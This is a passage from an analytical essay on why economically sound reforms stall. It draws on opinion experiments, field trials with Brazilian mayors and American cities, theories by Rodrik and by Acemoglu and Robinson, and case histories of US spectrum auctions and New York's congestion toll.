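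Canada and Switzerland help separate ignorance from distrust because both already paid climate rebates, so people there did not have to trust a promise about the future. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a study by Matto Mildenberger and others, which found that people in these countries underestimated what they were receiving. Telling them the true amount had very little effect on support in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty explains this result better than ignorance or fear of a broken promise.

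Disagreement over fairness is different again. In the rich countries of the 20-country survey, support for a carbon tax depended heavily on who would get the money:

| Use of the revenue | Support in rich countries |
|---|---|
| Environmental infrastructure | 63% |
| Cash for the poorest households | 54% |
| Equal cash for every household | 38% |
| Lower corporate taxes | 37% |

Economists usually propose equal payments, which already favor the poor. Some people may prefer targeted payments because they don't realize this, but others understand it and want the poor to get more. The second group considers equal payments a worse policy, so a clearer explanation would not win them over.

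### Explaining free trade

Almost all economists think freer trade does more good than harm, and Caplan treated opposition to it as a typical error. Stantcheva (2023), in *Understanding of Trade*, tested what changes Americans' minds. In 2019 she showed videos to some of 1,771 respondents. One explained how trade can make firms more productive, another explained that some workers lose and that the government can help them, and a longer one covered both. In 2020 she asked some of another 2,148 people, all in the labor force, to think about how trade affected their jobs or their shopping.

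| What respondents saw | Change in support for freer trade |
|---|---|
| Video on productivity | +13 points |
| Video on winners and losers | 0 |
| Video on both | +4 points, within the margin of error |
| Questions about their own job | −7 points |
| Questions about their own shopping | +3 points, within the margin of error |

Support was 63% among people who saw neither the productivity video nor the fuller explanation and were not asked about jobs. The video raised support substantially, but the fuller explanation had little or no effect. A campaign could win support by telling voters only about productivity, but it would be withholding part of the explanation. Asking people about jobs lowered support without giving them any new facts, so what voters are thinking about when they answer can matter as much as what they know.

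Respondents who saw the video about winners and losers became more favorable to redistribution. Stantcheva also found that the best predictor of support for free trade was the belief that policy can compensate the losers. Someone who doubts that policy can do this may understand trade very well, since the winners seldom compensate the losers.

Her respondents also supported trade more in general than in particular cases. Although 63% wanted fewer barriers, 78% wanted to protect American producers of food or cars. An industry that wants a tariff can therefore ask for an exception that most voters already like, without having to persuade them to reject free trade in general.

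All these experiments measured opinions, usually within minutes of the explanation. Votes may be harder to change, although Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of a Nevada ballot on renewable energy in which information about how well the policy would work affected voting.

### Brazilian mayors who wanted to know

Officials have more reason than voters to learn what works, because their decisions take effect. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors are useful to study because each has wide power over local policy.

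In one experiment, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much a program for young children would improve test scores if their own town adopted it. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could spend some to learn the result of a real study. The official named the most tickets she would spend, and a computer then drew a number at random. If the number was below her limit, she spent that many tickets and saw the result. Naming a false limit could only hurt her, since she might spend more tickets than the result was worth to her if the limit was too high, or miss a result she wanted if it was too low.

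The officials were willing to pay about $36 on average, assuming a reasonable value for the tickets. Those who saw a result moved their guess roughly a third of the way toward it, though about a quarter did not change their guess at all. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was smaller than statistics would justify. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favored results that confirmed what they already believed.

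The other experiment measured what towns did. In late 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A speaker presented trials in which letters had raised tax payments, such as one in Peru where simple reminders increased compliance by 10%. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

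Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the towns to ask whether they used reminders. Among towns that had not been invited, 32% did. Mayors who chose to attend the session may have been keener than others, so Hjort and colleagues compared all invited towns with all uninvited ones. Invited towns were about 4 percentage points more likely to use reminders. Dividing this by the share of invited mayors who attended gives an effect of about 10 points for attending, with a wide margin of error, from about zero to 21 points.

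This is the best evidence here that officials' ignorance keeps useful policies from spreading. Tax officials who had not attended also held more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests the mayors passed the information on. Mayors who could not run again responded about as much as the others, so mayors were probably not acting just to win votes.

But ignorance explains only part of the gap. Out of 100 towns like these, 32 would send reminders even if their mayor did not attend, and about 10 more would send them if the mayor did. The other 58 would not send them even after the mayor had heard the evidence, although the letters are cheap.

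### Results that American cities did not use

Cities in the United States have ignored evidence they helped produce. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. The trials compared randomly chosen groups of residents to test small changes to letters, postcards and emails, such as plainer wording on a notice about an unpaid fine.

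The researchers contacted every department involved and found that the cities had gone on to use a tested improvement after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), a short brief on the study, compares the outcomes with the predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners:

| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 11% | 25% |
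| Improvement that could be chance | 23% | 25% |
| Statistically significant improvement | 47% | 30% |
| New communication | 30% | 12% |
| Change to an existing communication | 41% | 67% |

Whether a city kept a change depended mainly on whether it had already been sending the letter before the trial. A change that had worked in the trial was barely more likely to be kept than one that had failed, though the experts had expected evidence to matter most. Cities even dropped two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

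DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organizational inertia, the tendency of an office to keep doing what it already does. Suppose a city mails a tax notice to businesses every spring. An employee can improve the wording in an afternoon, and the new version will go out again next year without anyone deciding anything. If the trial instead created a new text message, the message will stop when the trial ends unless somebody assigns staff, gets a list of phone numbers and remembers to send it again.

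Several facts support this explanation over the alternatives. Lobbying or political opposition is unlikely to be the cause, because few people have a reason to campaign against a clearer parking notice, and the cities had settled legal and political objections before each trial began. Ignorance of the results is also unlikely, because the cities received a report and a presentation, and 14 of the 15 employees who later mentioned the results remembered them correctly. Printing costs cannot be the main reason, because the gap between new and existing communications was just as large for emails and other online messages. The gap also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

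Evidence did seem to affect adoption when cities already sent the communication being tested. In these trials, cities adopted 90% of the changes that had produced a significant improvement and 45% of the rest. There were only 21 such trials, so these percentages are rough. Trials were also not randomly assigned to new or existing communications, so departments that already wrote to residents may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

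City employees gave a similar account when DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would help them adopt successful changes. They ranked attention from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. One wrote that if a manager does not expect employees to do this work, "it falls off their priority list". The cities lost most of the possible gains through this neglect. If they had kept every change that worked, the average trial would have improved its target, such as the share of people paying on time, by 2.7 percentage points. With the changes they actually kept, the average improvement was 0.9 points.

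Inertia may also explain why so many Brazilian towns did nothing. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session more easily persuaded towns that were already sending letters, though other models fit the data about as well. They also cite a review of projects funded by the American aid agency that found innovations were three times as likely to spread if they used an existing distribution network, though these may also have been cheaper to expand.

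The obstruction claim does not easily explain the American trials. The responsible office had tested good options, and most of them went unused even though no lobby blocked them. One could call this a failure of incentives, since no employee gains much by keeping a new letter in use, but it occurs inside one office, and neither campaign finance rules nor a better bargain between winners and losers would fix it.

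Yet neither study provides much evidence about reforms that would hurt an organized group. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap and not obviously controversial, and the American cities tested only what they could plausibly adopt. A mayor who learns that reminders work can send them, but if she learns that her city should abolish taxi licenses, she still has to face the license owners. Inertia may even help such groups, because they benefit when offices are slow to change existing rules. Hjort and colleagues suggest repeating their work with more expensive and difficult policies. For this dispute, the most useful version would give mayors equally strong evidence about two reforms, only one of which a local industry opposes, and track which they adopt.

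## Whether a reform that cannot pass is a good option

Patri Friedman's view of what blocks good reforms holds only if somebody already knows of a better option and that option is still better once its effects on politics are counted. Both premises are easy to accept for a clearer parking notice but harder to accept for a reform that would make powerful people lose money or office, because economists often judge such a reform without asking who would have to agree to it or what those people would do next.

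### Interests need ideas

Rodrik accepts that powerful groups pursue their interests, but argues that to do so they need ideas about what they want, how the world works and what they can do. Economists who model politics usually fix these ideas in advance, so their results depend partly on which ideas they chose.

It is fairly safe to assume that a company wants profit, but much less clear what a president, a party or a voter wants. Rodrik cites the philosopher Jon Elster's point that seventeenth-century French nobles may have cared as much about honor and glory as about wealth. A voter might see herself mainly as a teacher, an evangelical or a member of the middle class, and each identity could lead her to a different view of the same tax.

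Beliefs about how the economy works matter too. In the 1950s and 1960s, many governments in poor countries thought people there hardly responded to prices, so they expected planning to do little harm. These governments moved toward markets as research showed that the poor respond to prices as much as the rich do. American banks that wanted looser regulation before the 2008 financial crisis needed a respectable argument that it would help everybody, because they could not win by saying it would make them richer.

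Events do not always correct a mistaken belief. If unemployment suddenly rises, a Keynesian may conclude that monetary policy is too tight, while a monetarist may conclude that it is even looser than he thought and that fear of inflation is discouraging employers.

Rodrik puts most weight on ideas about what people can do. Politicians can invent new packages, coalitions or institutions, unlike a shopper choosing among the goods on a shelf. Suppose an economist's model gives a government only two options, keeping a tariff or abolishing it. The model will predict that the protected industry blocks abolition, but perhaps only because the economist left out a third option that the industry would accept.

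### The political transformation frontier

Suppose a small elite can veto any policy and always chooses the one that gives it the most income. The table shows the most the elite can earn at each level of income for everyone else.

| Citizens' income | Elite's income with known policies | Elite's income with a new design |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 22 |
| 60 | 12 | 28 |
| 80 | 5 | 15 |

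With known policies, the elite at first gains from growth because richer citizens pay more tax. Once citizens' income passes 40, the elite loses from further growth because citizens can then organize and remove it from power. It therefore blocks growth beyond 40, although total income would rise from 60 to 85 if citizens' income reached 80.

Rodrik calls the curve described by the middle column the political transformation frontier. A new political idea can move it outward, much as a new technology lets a factory produce more from the same materials. With the new design, the elite is as powerful and selfish as before, but it does best when citizens earn 60, and total income rises to 88.

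A design that pleases the elite may not help anyone else. Rodrik gives the example of an elite that persuades other people that very low capital taxes are good for them.

Rodrik also points to rulers who shared Francis I of Austria's fear but found a way to industrialize. Japan's leaders strengthened the central bureaucracy while they modernized the country after 1868, and Germany's landowning nobles allied with the new industrialists. Rodrik asks why other rulers did not try something similar. They may have lacked the idea, but they may also have lacked a capable bureaucracy or industrialists willing to make a deal.

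### China's two prices and South Africa's provinces

In the 1970s Chinese farmers had to deliver grain to the state at low fixed prices, and the state used it to feed city workers cheaply. Abolishing the system would have raised output but deprived the state of revenue and the workers of cheap food. From the late 1970s the government kept the compulsory deliveries and let farmers sell anything beyond them at market prices.

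Suppose a farm must deliver 100 sacks at 2 yuan each, the market price is 5, and growing one more sack costs 4. The farm stops at 100 sacks if the state also pays 2 for extra grain, but grows more if it can sell the extra for 5. Full liberalization would give the farm the same reason to grow more, but the state would have to pay 500 yuan for the 100 sacks it used to buy for 200. With two prices, the farm gains at no loss to the state, as long as the state can still enforce the deliveries.

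China treated foreign trade in a similar way. It let companies in special economic zones trade almost freely but kept its restrictions elsewhere until the late 1990s. Those restrictions protected jobs in inefficient state enterprises. The Communist Party became richer and stronger.

South Africa's white minority faced a commitment problem. International sanctions were hurting the economy, and whites could have been better off under democracy if they had been sure that a government elected by the black majority would not take their property. Nelson Mandela said in 1991 that the new system might need "an inbuilt mechanism which makes it impossible for one group to suppress the other".

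South Africa's 1994 settlement left important public services to the provinces and drew the borders so that whites would keep control of at least one important province, the Western Cape. Rodrik relies on Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld, who describe the result as a "hostage game". If the national government taxed whites too heavily, the Western Cape could cut services to its black residents. Suppose the government's supporters would gain 10 from a heavy tax but lose 12 from the cuts. The government would then keep taxes moderate for its own supporters' sake, so whites would not have to trust it.

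These are good examples of designs that made a deal possible, but the balance of power also changed in both countries. By Rodrik's account, the Chinese leadership refused to consider market reforms until Mao died. In South Africa, sanctions had made it more expensive for the white government to hold out. The new designs may have been necessary, but the cases do not show that they would have been enough under Mao or without sanctions.

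### Missing ideas and blocked reforms

Rodrik thinks a blocked reform is often a sign that nobody has yet found a version powerful people would accept. This seems to contradict the obstruction claim, though that depends largely on what counts as a good option. If an option is good only when it can pass, no good option is ever blocked, and the claim is false by definition. But if political feasibility is ignored, any unadopted reform that an economist favors can count as evidence of obstruction.

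Both accounts are needed to explain grain pricing in China. Economists elsewhere already knew that free prices would raise output, but the government obstructed them because it had a strong interest in doing so. The two-price system was a better option for a government with that interest, but planners had not thought of it. They got the idea from farmers who were already selling grain illegally. Rodrik's theory therefore depends on obstruction to explain why the government wanted a second design.

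Rodrik complains that theories of vested interests explain too much after the event. If a reform passes, supporters of these theories can say that the interests were weaker than they looked. His own theory has the same weakness, because whenever a reform fails he can say that nobody had found the right idea. A fair test would be to identify in advance the people who can veto a reform, work out what each would lose, and check whether the proposal compensates them. If they accept a proposal that does so soon after someone invents it, the obstacle was the lack of an idea. If they understand it but still reject it for years, the obstacle is something else, perhaps a promise they don't trust.

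The depreciating license for new radio licenses comes close to meeting Rodrik's standard for a political idea. Posner and Weyl's COST on existing homes does not yet meet it, because the dividend would not fully compensate many owners.

Good policy designs also spread less easily than the comparison with technology suggests. Governments around the world copied Mexico's cash grants and China's economic zones, but a borrowed policy can be a poor fit for the country that adopts it. Rodrik and Sharun Mukand argue that politicians may copy anyway, because voters who cannot judge a policy may suspect politicians of using a local experiment to enrich themselves.

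### Reforms that strengthen the wrong people

A reform that does pass can still leave a country worse off. Acemoglu and Robinson show this with a model of two periods. Let *x* be today's policy, π(*x*) the balance of power that it leaves behind, and ξ the rule by which that balance produces tomorrow's policy. Total welfare is

*W*₁(*x*) + *W*₂(ξ(π(*x*))).

An economist who looks only at the present chooses the *x* that maximizes *W*₁. That choice is right only if today's policy has no effect on power, or power has no effect on later policy. Otherwise, a reform that gains 10 now could help a dominant group obtain a policy that loses 15 later.

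Although Acemoglu and Robinson do not recommend leaving every market failure alone, they advise particular care with reforms that enrich already dominant groups or weaken their opponents. That is why they worry about curbing unions. In Brazil, under the military dictatorship, a strike at the Scânia truck factory set off a wave of strikes and led, a year later, to the founding of the Workers' Party, which helped force the military from power. Its leader, Lula, later recalled that "in struggling for wages, the working class won a political victory".

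Most economists supported privatizing Russia's state companies and argued mainly about how fast to do it. Some of the government's advisers expected private ownership to keep politicians from interfering in business. The government gave every adult a voucher for buying shares, and by January 1993, 97% of Russians had claimed theirs. But workers and managers could buy 51% of their company's voting shares at a discount, partly with the company's own money.

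In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from banks and pledged its shares in twelve very profitable companies, mostly in energy. It never intended to repay the loans. The banks then held auctions in which outside bids did not count, and bought the shares themselves. By 2005, 71% of medium and large companies had a single shareholder who owned half the stock.

Some of the new owners invested heavily, so the sales may have helped the economy at first. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the inequality they created, and the sense that the winners had cheated, turned Russians against reform and helped Vladimir Putin build an authoritarian government. It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Their evidence is also a stronger argument against the way Russia sold its companies than against private ownership, because economics textbooks do not recommend auctions in which only the seller's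 friends bid.

On December 27, 1971, Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, agreed with the International Monetary Fund on a package that included a 44% devaluation. Economists had good reasons to want the devaluation, because the country was short of foreign currency. But the old exchange rate had favored city dwellers, whose support Busia needed. Riots followed, and about two weeks after the agreement the army overthrew him and reversed the devaluation.

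Acemoglu and Robinson describe how early deregulation helped the American financial industry to grow. The industry's political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006, and it won further deregulation, which they think contributed to the 2008 crisis. That deregulation included a 1999 law that ended most of the separation between ordinary banks and investment banks. Blinder disagrees about this law. In *The Lamppost Theory of Economic Policy*, he says it had almost nothing to do with the crisis, because most of the reckless firms had never combined the two businesses.

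Rodrik thinks Acemoglu and Robinson are too pessimistic because they treat interests as largely fixed. He wants reformers to look for a design that avoids the political damage. That is good advice when such a design exists, but recognizing one still requires the analysis that Acemoglu and Robinson ask for.

### How far economists agree

The premise that somebody knows a better option is strongest where specialists agree. In 2013, Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl tested how much economists agree, using answers from a panel of prominent economists that the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls about policy. They found broad agreement on many issues, especially those with a lot of research behind them, and no sign of separate liberal and conservative camps.

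This agreement is good evidence that economists know something useful about well-studied policies. It is weaker evidence that their preferred policies are better once political effects are counted, because people who understand prices and incentives may still forecast politics badly. In Russia, economists broadly agreed on private ownership, but many misjudged its political effects. Economists also disagree about new designs such as the COST, which Hanson would use for land but Henderson found horrific.

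Blinder thinks economists also lose influence because they work on only one of the four "rings" of policymaking, substance, and leave politics, message and process to others. They may say that a trade agreement will make the country richer within ten years and treat the years before then as a detail. But a 55-year-old steelworker who loses his job may never find another that pays as well, and his representative in Congress cannot ignore him.

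How a reform is pursued can decide whether it passes, even when its content stays the same. In 2017 the Trump administration asked Congress to repeal the health care law, then to cut taxes, and left infrastructure for later. The repeal failed, and the tax cuts passed without a single Democratic vote. Blinder suspects that starting with infrastructure would have created some goodwill and changed what followed. Nobody can check that guess, but it shows how a reform could fail even if it is sound and no lobby blocks it.

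Blinder's example of a good reform that cannot pass is a new tax code. Congress would set the broad aims, such as how much more the rich should pay, and a group of experts would write the details for a single yes-or-no vote. Blinder puts the chance that this procedure would produce a better tax code at about 100% and the chance that Congress would agree to it at about zero, since politicians put every loophole there for a reason. But he notes that the United States passed a thorough tax reform in 1986, so a tax system full of loopholes can sometimes be reformed.

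### Caplan's rule

Blinder advises economists to accept ugly compromises. If politics distorts their proposal, they should ask whether the result is better than the other flawed alternatives. Caplan asks whether the distorted policy is better than nothing. In his Bet On It post *If the Only Way You Can Get Your Great Idea Implemented*, he argues that people should apply a cost-benefit test to the policy a government would actually adopt. If that policy fails the test, they should oppose government action, however good the textbook version is.

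He was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had written that a policy relying mainly on carbon taxes could not win enough support. Krugman preferred a Green New Deal, with large public projects that would create jobs and bring many voters immediate benefits. Suppose cutting emissions is worth 50 and a carbon tax would cost 20, for a net gain of 30. If the version that can pass costs 70, doing nothing is better by 20. If it costs 40, the net gain is 10, which is much less than the tax would bring but still better than nothing.

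The rule is sensible, and it removes an easy excuse for bad policy. It doesn't show that the Green New Deal fails, because that depends on the numbers, and Caplan refers to mainstream estimates of the harm from warming without giving any figures. He suggests deregulating nuclear power instead, but by his own rule he should judge the nuclear law Congress would actually pass, which might be as far from his ideal as the Green New Deal is from a carbon tax.

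Applying the rule to the COST means focusing on the likely exemptions rather than the best tax rate. A legislature might exempt homes to please voters and let companies list whole factories as one item to please business. Few assets would then change hands, but owners would still have to keep the register up to date. Weyl and Zhang's estimates would barely apply to that law.

### How Posner and Weyl expected reform to begin

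Posner and Weyl thought the usual proposals of left and right were exhausted. Dagan reports that they compared the mix of rising inequality and slow growth with the stagflation of the 1970s, when high inflation and unemployment together discredited the Keynesian consensus. They thought such a crisis creates an opening for new ideas.

Weyl, speaking only for himself, later wrote in *RadicalxChange Academic Agenda* that he had meant the book to launch a social movement. He disliked the usual way economists influence policy, which the economist Alvin Roth called "whispering in the ear of princes". He preferred to follow Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, who wrote for magazines with millions of readers. Weyl set up the RadicalxChange foundation in August 2018, and within months he knew of almost a hundred local groups. By his rough count, companies had put several billion dollars into projects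 based on the book or on closely related ideas, about half of them involving blockchains.

Start-ups and small trials do not need a legislature's approval. They can also expose mistakes while few people are affected, which is useful because Weyl already thought that about half of the book was wrong or missing something important. But people join them by choice, so they cannot show whether homeowners would accept a compulsory tax. A movement might eventually persuade voters to accept one, although a few thousand enthusiasts are far short of a majority.

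Quadratic voting has a further problem, because it is meant to weaken special interests but would have to pass through a political system they influence. In *Inside or Outside the System?*, published in 2013, five years before the book, Posner and Vermeule criticized this kind of circularity. They used the term "inside/outside fallacy" for the mistake of legal scholars who explain that officials are selfish or partisan and then ask the same officials to adopt a public-spirited solution. They were writing about public law, mostly judges, but the criticism fits quadratic voting too. If lobbies control legislators so firmly that only a new voting rule can defeat them, legislators have no reason to adopt the rule.

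Posner and Vermeule discuss several reasons officials might support a reform that seems unable to pass. Some officials may care about the public interest, or a crisis may briefly make them care. Either is possible, but a reformer who relies on this has to explain why these officials, or this moment, would be different. The solution the two find most satisfying is to show officials that a reform would serve their own interests. In the US Senate, for example, both parties protect the filibuster, which lets a minority block bills, because each expects to need it later. They might give it up if they became convinced that gridlock was hurting them both.

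This is close to Rodrik's advice, and it fits Colorado, where Democratic lawmakers adopted a quadratic survey because they needed a way to rank their own bills. The Colorado case also shows that the circle is not complete, since a lobby strong enough to win a subsidy may still have no reason to fight an advisory poll. Its resistance should grow as the votes become binding and threaten its income.

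### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (August 2019), Weyl criticized technocracy, the outlook behind much of his own work. He defined it as leaving most policy to experts who use formal methods to produce the best results. Every formal model leaves something out, and experts are likely to miss the same things because they come from similar backgrounds. Outsiders often know what is missing, but they cannot point it out unless they understand the design.

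Weyl wanted designers to balance three aims: optimality (how well a design works inside the model), fidelity (how well the model matches the world) and legibility (how easily the public can understand and criticize the design). He thought experts neglected legibility most, and said that *Radical Markets* had many of the same faults. The aims can conflict. For example, Gitcoin's discount for connected donors accounts for friendships that the original formula left out, but it is harder for donors to check.

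Many of his examples are planning disasters, such as Brasília, the Brazilian capital, which architects designed to look impressive from above and many residents disliked. He also blames the failures of privatization in eastern Europe on a small group of Harvard experts who hardly consulted the public, but Acemoglu and Robinson say that Boris Yeltsin's own ministers devised Russia's plan.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that critics of technocracy choose their cases selectively, since experts also pushed through compulsory vaccination and the American highway system against popular protests. He added that Weyl's examples do not fit Weyl's own definition of technocracy. For example, Brasília's architect never built a test village and compared it with an ordinary one, as a believer in evidence would have done.

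Alexander mainly argues that a formal rule is useful because it limits what people can do. A short program that divides a state into compact voting districts may slightly favor one party, but much less than politicians who draw each border to suit themselves. Anyone can inspect the program, unlike an official's intuition. He also warns that consultation can stop useful projects. In the San Francisco Bay Area, he writes, planners consult neighbors who usually want nothing built near them, and the result is a severe housing shortage.

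In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew too little about some of the people he had criticized. He denied opposing formal rules, saying he was best known for designing them. He wanted the public to adopt such rules after open discussion in terms that people outside the field could accept. He also objected to Alexander's example of American school desegregation, because the court rulings had followed decades of activism.

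Weyl and Alexander disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. A simple rule that anyone can check is legible, as Weyl wants, and protects against bias, as Alexander wants. It is harder to decide what to do when the public understands a proposal and still rejects it. If objectors have found a harm that the designers overlooked, such as a family losing its neighbors in a forced sale, the design needs work and the rejection may be right. If they only repeat that they would lose money, and the designers have already counted that loss, the rejection looks more like obstruction.

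## Four reforms that waited decades

Economists have spent decades asking governments to auction radio licenses, charge for crowded roads, put a price on carbon emissions, and tax land while loosening building rules. Each proposal has a known starting date and a public record of who resisted it, so readers can see what delayed it and which obstacles were eventually overcome.

### Auctioning the airwaves

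From 1927 the US government gave radio licenses away. Officials compared applicants at hearings and chose the one they thought would best serve the public interest. In 1951 Leo Herzel, a student writing in a law review, proposed selling licenses to the highest bidder, and Coase made the full argument in 1959. When Coase explained it to the FCC, the first question was whether it was "all a big joke", according to Clemson University (2017). Two commissioners later said an auction was about as likely as the Easter Bunny winning the Preakness, a horse race.

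Coase thought the free licenses were a mistake, made because nobody had seriously considered using prices. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, collected evidence against that explanation. The House of Representatives passed a bill to charge for licenses in 1932. A congressman introduced a bill to auction television licenses in 1958, a year before Coase's article. President Carter asked for auctions in 1979, and from 1981 the FCC and the White House budget office asked for them almost every year. Congress kept refusing, so ignorance among officials cannot explain at least the last fourteen years of delay.

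Hazlett thinks the free licenses were part of a trade. Established broadcasters got protection from new competitors, and one economist estimated that about 80% of the main television stations' profits were rent from their licenses. In return, politicians gained influence over programs, which the Constitution bars them from controlling directly. A station had to renew its license every few years. If the license was worth $100 million and the station annoyed regulators enough to raise the chance of losing it by one percentage point, that would cost the station $1 million on average. In the 1970s the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, used private meetings and phone calls to press the networks into showing family programs in the early evening.

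Broadcasters had a more respectable argument for free licenses. Their trade association said fees would break an understanding that stations could use the airwaves free in exchange for public service. Hazlett replies that the government could write any duty into a license and then auction it, and that researchers had found stations were not providing the promised service anyway. The argument is therefore weak, but some people sincerely believed it. Henry Geller, once the FCC's top lawyer, championed the system for years before concluding that it had failed.

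By 1981 the FCC had more than 1,400 cellular telephone licenses to hand out and again asked for auctions, but Congress authorized lotteries instead. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, about 280 for each license, and many came from companies that existed only on paper. Applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the process, and many winners quickly resold their licenses to real telephone companies.

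Mobile phones eventually undermined the old trade, because politicians had little to gain from influencing private calls. In 1967 broadcasting was economically about six times as large as mobile radio services. By 1990 the cellular licenses for American cities were worth about $80 billion, while all radio and television licenses together were worth $11.5 billion. The government also wanted money to reduce its deficit. In 1993 Congress authorized auctions in a budget law, which avoids many of the obstacles that ordinary communications bills face in committee.

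The law contained large concessions. It exempted free radio and television and applied only to new licenses, so no existing holder had to bid to keep one. Some people already waiting for a lottery kept their places. Congress at first authorized auctions only through 1998, according to the Cato Institute. The FCC then gave small businesses easy credit, and several winning bidders went bankrupt.

The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licenses for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding. Sales passed $20 billion by April 1996 and reached about $115 billion by 2017. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* calls the reform "a textbook example of economic policy success". But the revenue overstates the benefit, because a payment from a phone company to the Treasury is a transfer. Companies could also buy licenses from lottery winners, so many licenses would have reached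 the same owners without an auction. The clearer gains are that applicants stopped wasting money on lotteries and the government could raise revenue without discouraging work.

In 2012 Congress went further and let the FCC pay television stations to give up frequencies that phone companies wanted. In the auction, which ended in 2017, buyers bid $19.8 billion, and the stations received about $10 billion of it. This is a rare case of winners buying out losers. It worked because the FCC ran the purchase and the sale together, so no station had to trust a promise of later payment. Even so, Congress let the FCC's power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023, during a dispute over military frequencies, and restored it only in July 2025.

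Of these reforms, spectrum auctions best support the obstruction claim. Officials knew about auctions, presidents from both parties wanted them, and Congress approved them only after exempting broadcasters, the industry with the most to lose. But legislators were protecting their own influence as well as broadcasters' profits, so a ban on lobbying might not have been enough.

### Charging for crowded streets

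A driver who joins a traffic jam notices her own delay but ignores the delay she causes others. Suppose 1,000 cars are crossing a bridge, and one more car slows each of them by 1.8 seconds. Together the other drivers lose 30 minutes, which is worth $10 if they value their time at $20 an hour. A driver who would gain only $4 from the trip should stay off the bridge, but without a toll she will cross.

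Vickrey spent much of his career on congestion pricing. In 1952 he proposed subway fares for New York that would rise at busy times, and in 1959 he told a congressional committee that Washington could charge drivers electronically. Singapore began charging drivers to enter its center in 1975, followed by London in 2003 and Stockholm in 2006.

In 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, proposed an $8 charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. The City Council approved a version of the plan by 30 votes to 20. In April 2008 the Democrats who controlled the State Assembly discussed it in private and declined to hold a vote, which cost the city $354 million in federal money. Many of them represented districts outside Manhattan, whose residents would have to pay to drive in. Because they never voted publicly, it is hard to tell whether they feared voters, disliked the plan or wanted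 to protect someone.

A subway crisis in 2017 made new money for public transportation urgent, and in April 2019 the state legislature approved a toll. Liman (2026) describes the delay that followed in *Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Duffy*, a federal court ruling. Highways built with federal aid must normally be free, so in June 2019 the state applied for permission under a pilot program that Congress created in 1991. Federal officials took until March 2021 to decide what kind of environmental review they wanted, and the review lasted until 2023. The toll began on January 5, 2025, almost six years after the legislature approved it.

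The state's governor, Kathy Hochul, caused the last part of the delay. On June 5, 2024, a few weeks before the toll was due to start at $15, she postponed it indefinitely. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) attributes the pause to Donald Trump, who had turned the toll into a major political controversy. A poll that month found that voters were nearly twice as likely to support the pause as to oppose it (Brachfeld, 2024, *Congestion pricing*). After the November election, Hochul revived the toll at $9, with increases to $15 planned by 2031. Voters' hostility and the election calendar explain this episode better than lobbying does.

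The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and collects the toll, reports large benefits. In the first year 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a fall of 11%, and morning rush-hour speeds at the crossings rose by an average of 23%, according to the MTA's *ICYMI* (2026). Hochul said the program had met or exceeded expectations "by every measure". The agreement with the federal government suggests a more mixed result:

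| Measure | Target for the opening phase | First-year result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone | −13.4% | −11% |
| Miles driven inside the zone | −6.4% | −7.1% |

The toll raised $562 million in 2025, according to TTNews' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*. It is supposed to support $15 billion of work on the transit system.

Independent researchers confirm the effect on traffic but not all of the other claims. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data to estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. They found little effect on air quality, but the MTA cites a Cornell University study that found a 22% fall in fine-particle pollution, so the claim about cleaner air remains uncertain. Consumer spending and foot traffic also hardly changed, which contradicts warnings that the toll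 would empty Manhattan's shops and gives the MTA little reason to connect the toll with the city's economic boom.

Most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the toll. An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week, not counting what the toll money buys. Much of this came from small time savings on trips outside the zone, where roads also became less crowded. Ambulance patients may have gained too. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that emergency response times improved soon after the toll began, with little sign that delays had moved to neighboring areas.

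Olson's theory predicts trouble for a policy with this pattern of gains and losses. Someone who drives across Queens may save a minute without knowing why, while a commuter who drives into the zone sees a $9 charge every day. The MTA says some of those commuters save up to 15 minutes each way. A driver who saves the full 30 minutes a day and values time at $20 an hour comes out $1 ahead, but at that rate anyone who saves less than 27 minutes loses.

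Opinion moved after the toll began. Siena College polled voters across the state and reported separate results for New York City:

| Poll | Statewide, for and against | New York City, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 29% to 51% | 32% to 56% |
| March 2025 | 33% to 40% | 42% to 35% |
| May 2025 | 39% to 41% | not reported here |
| June 2025 | 37% to 44% | more for than against |

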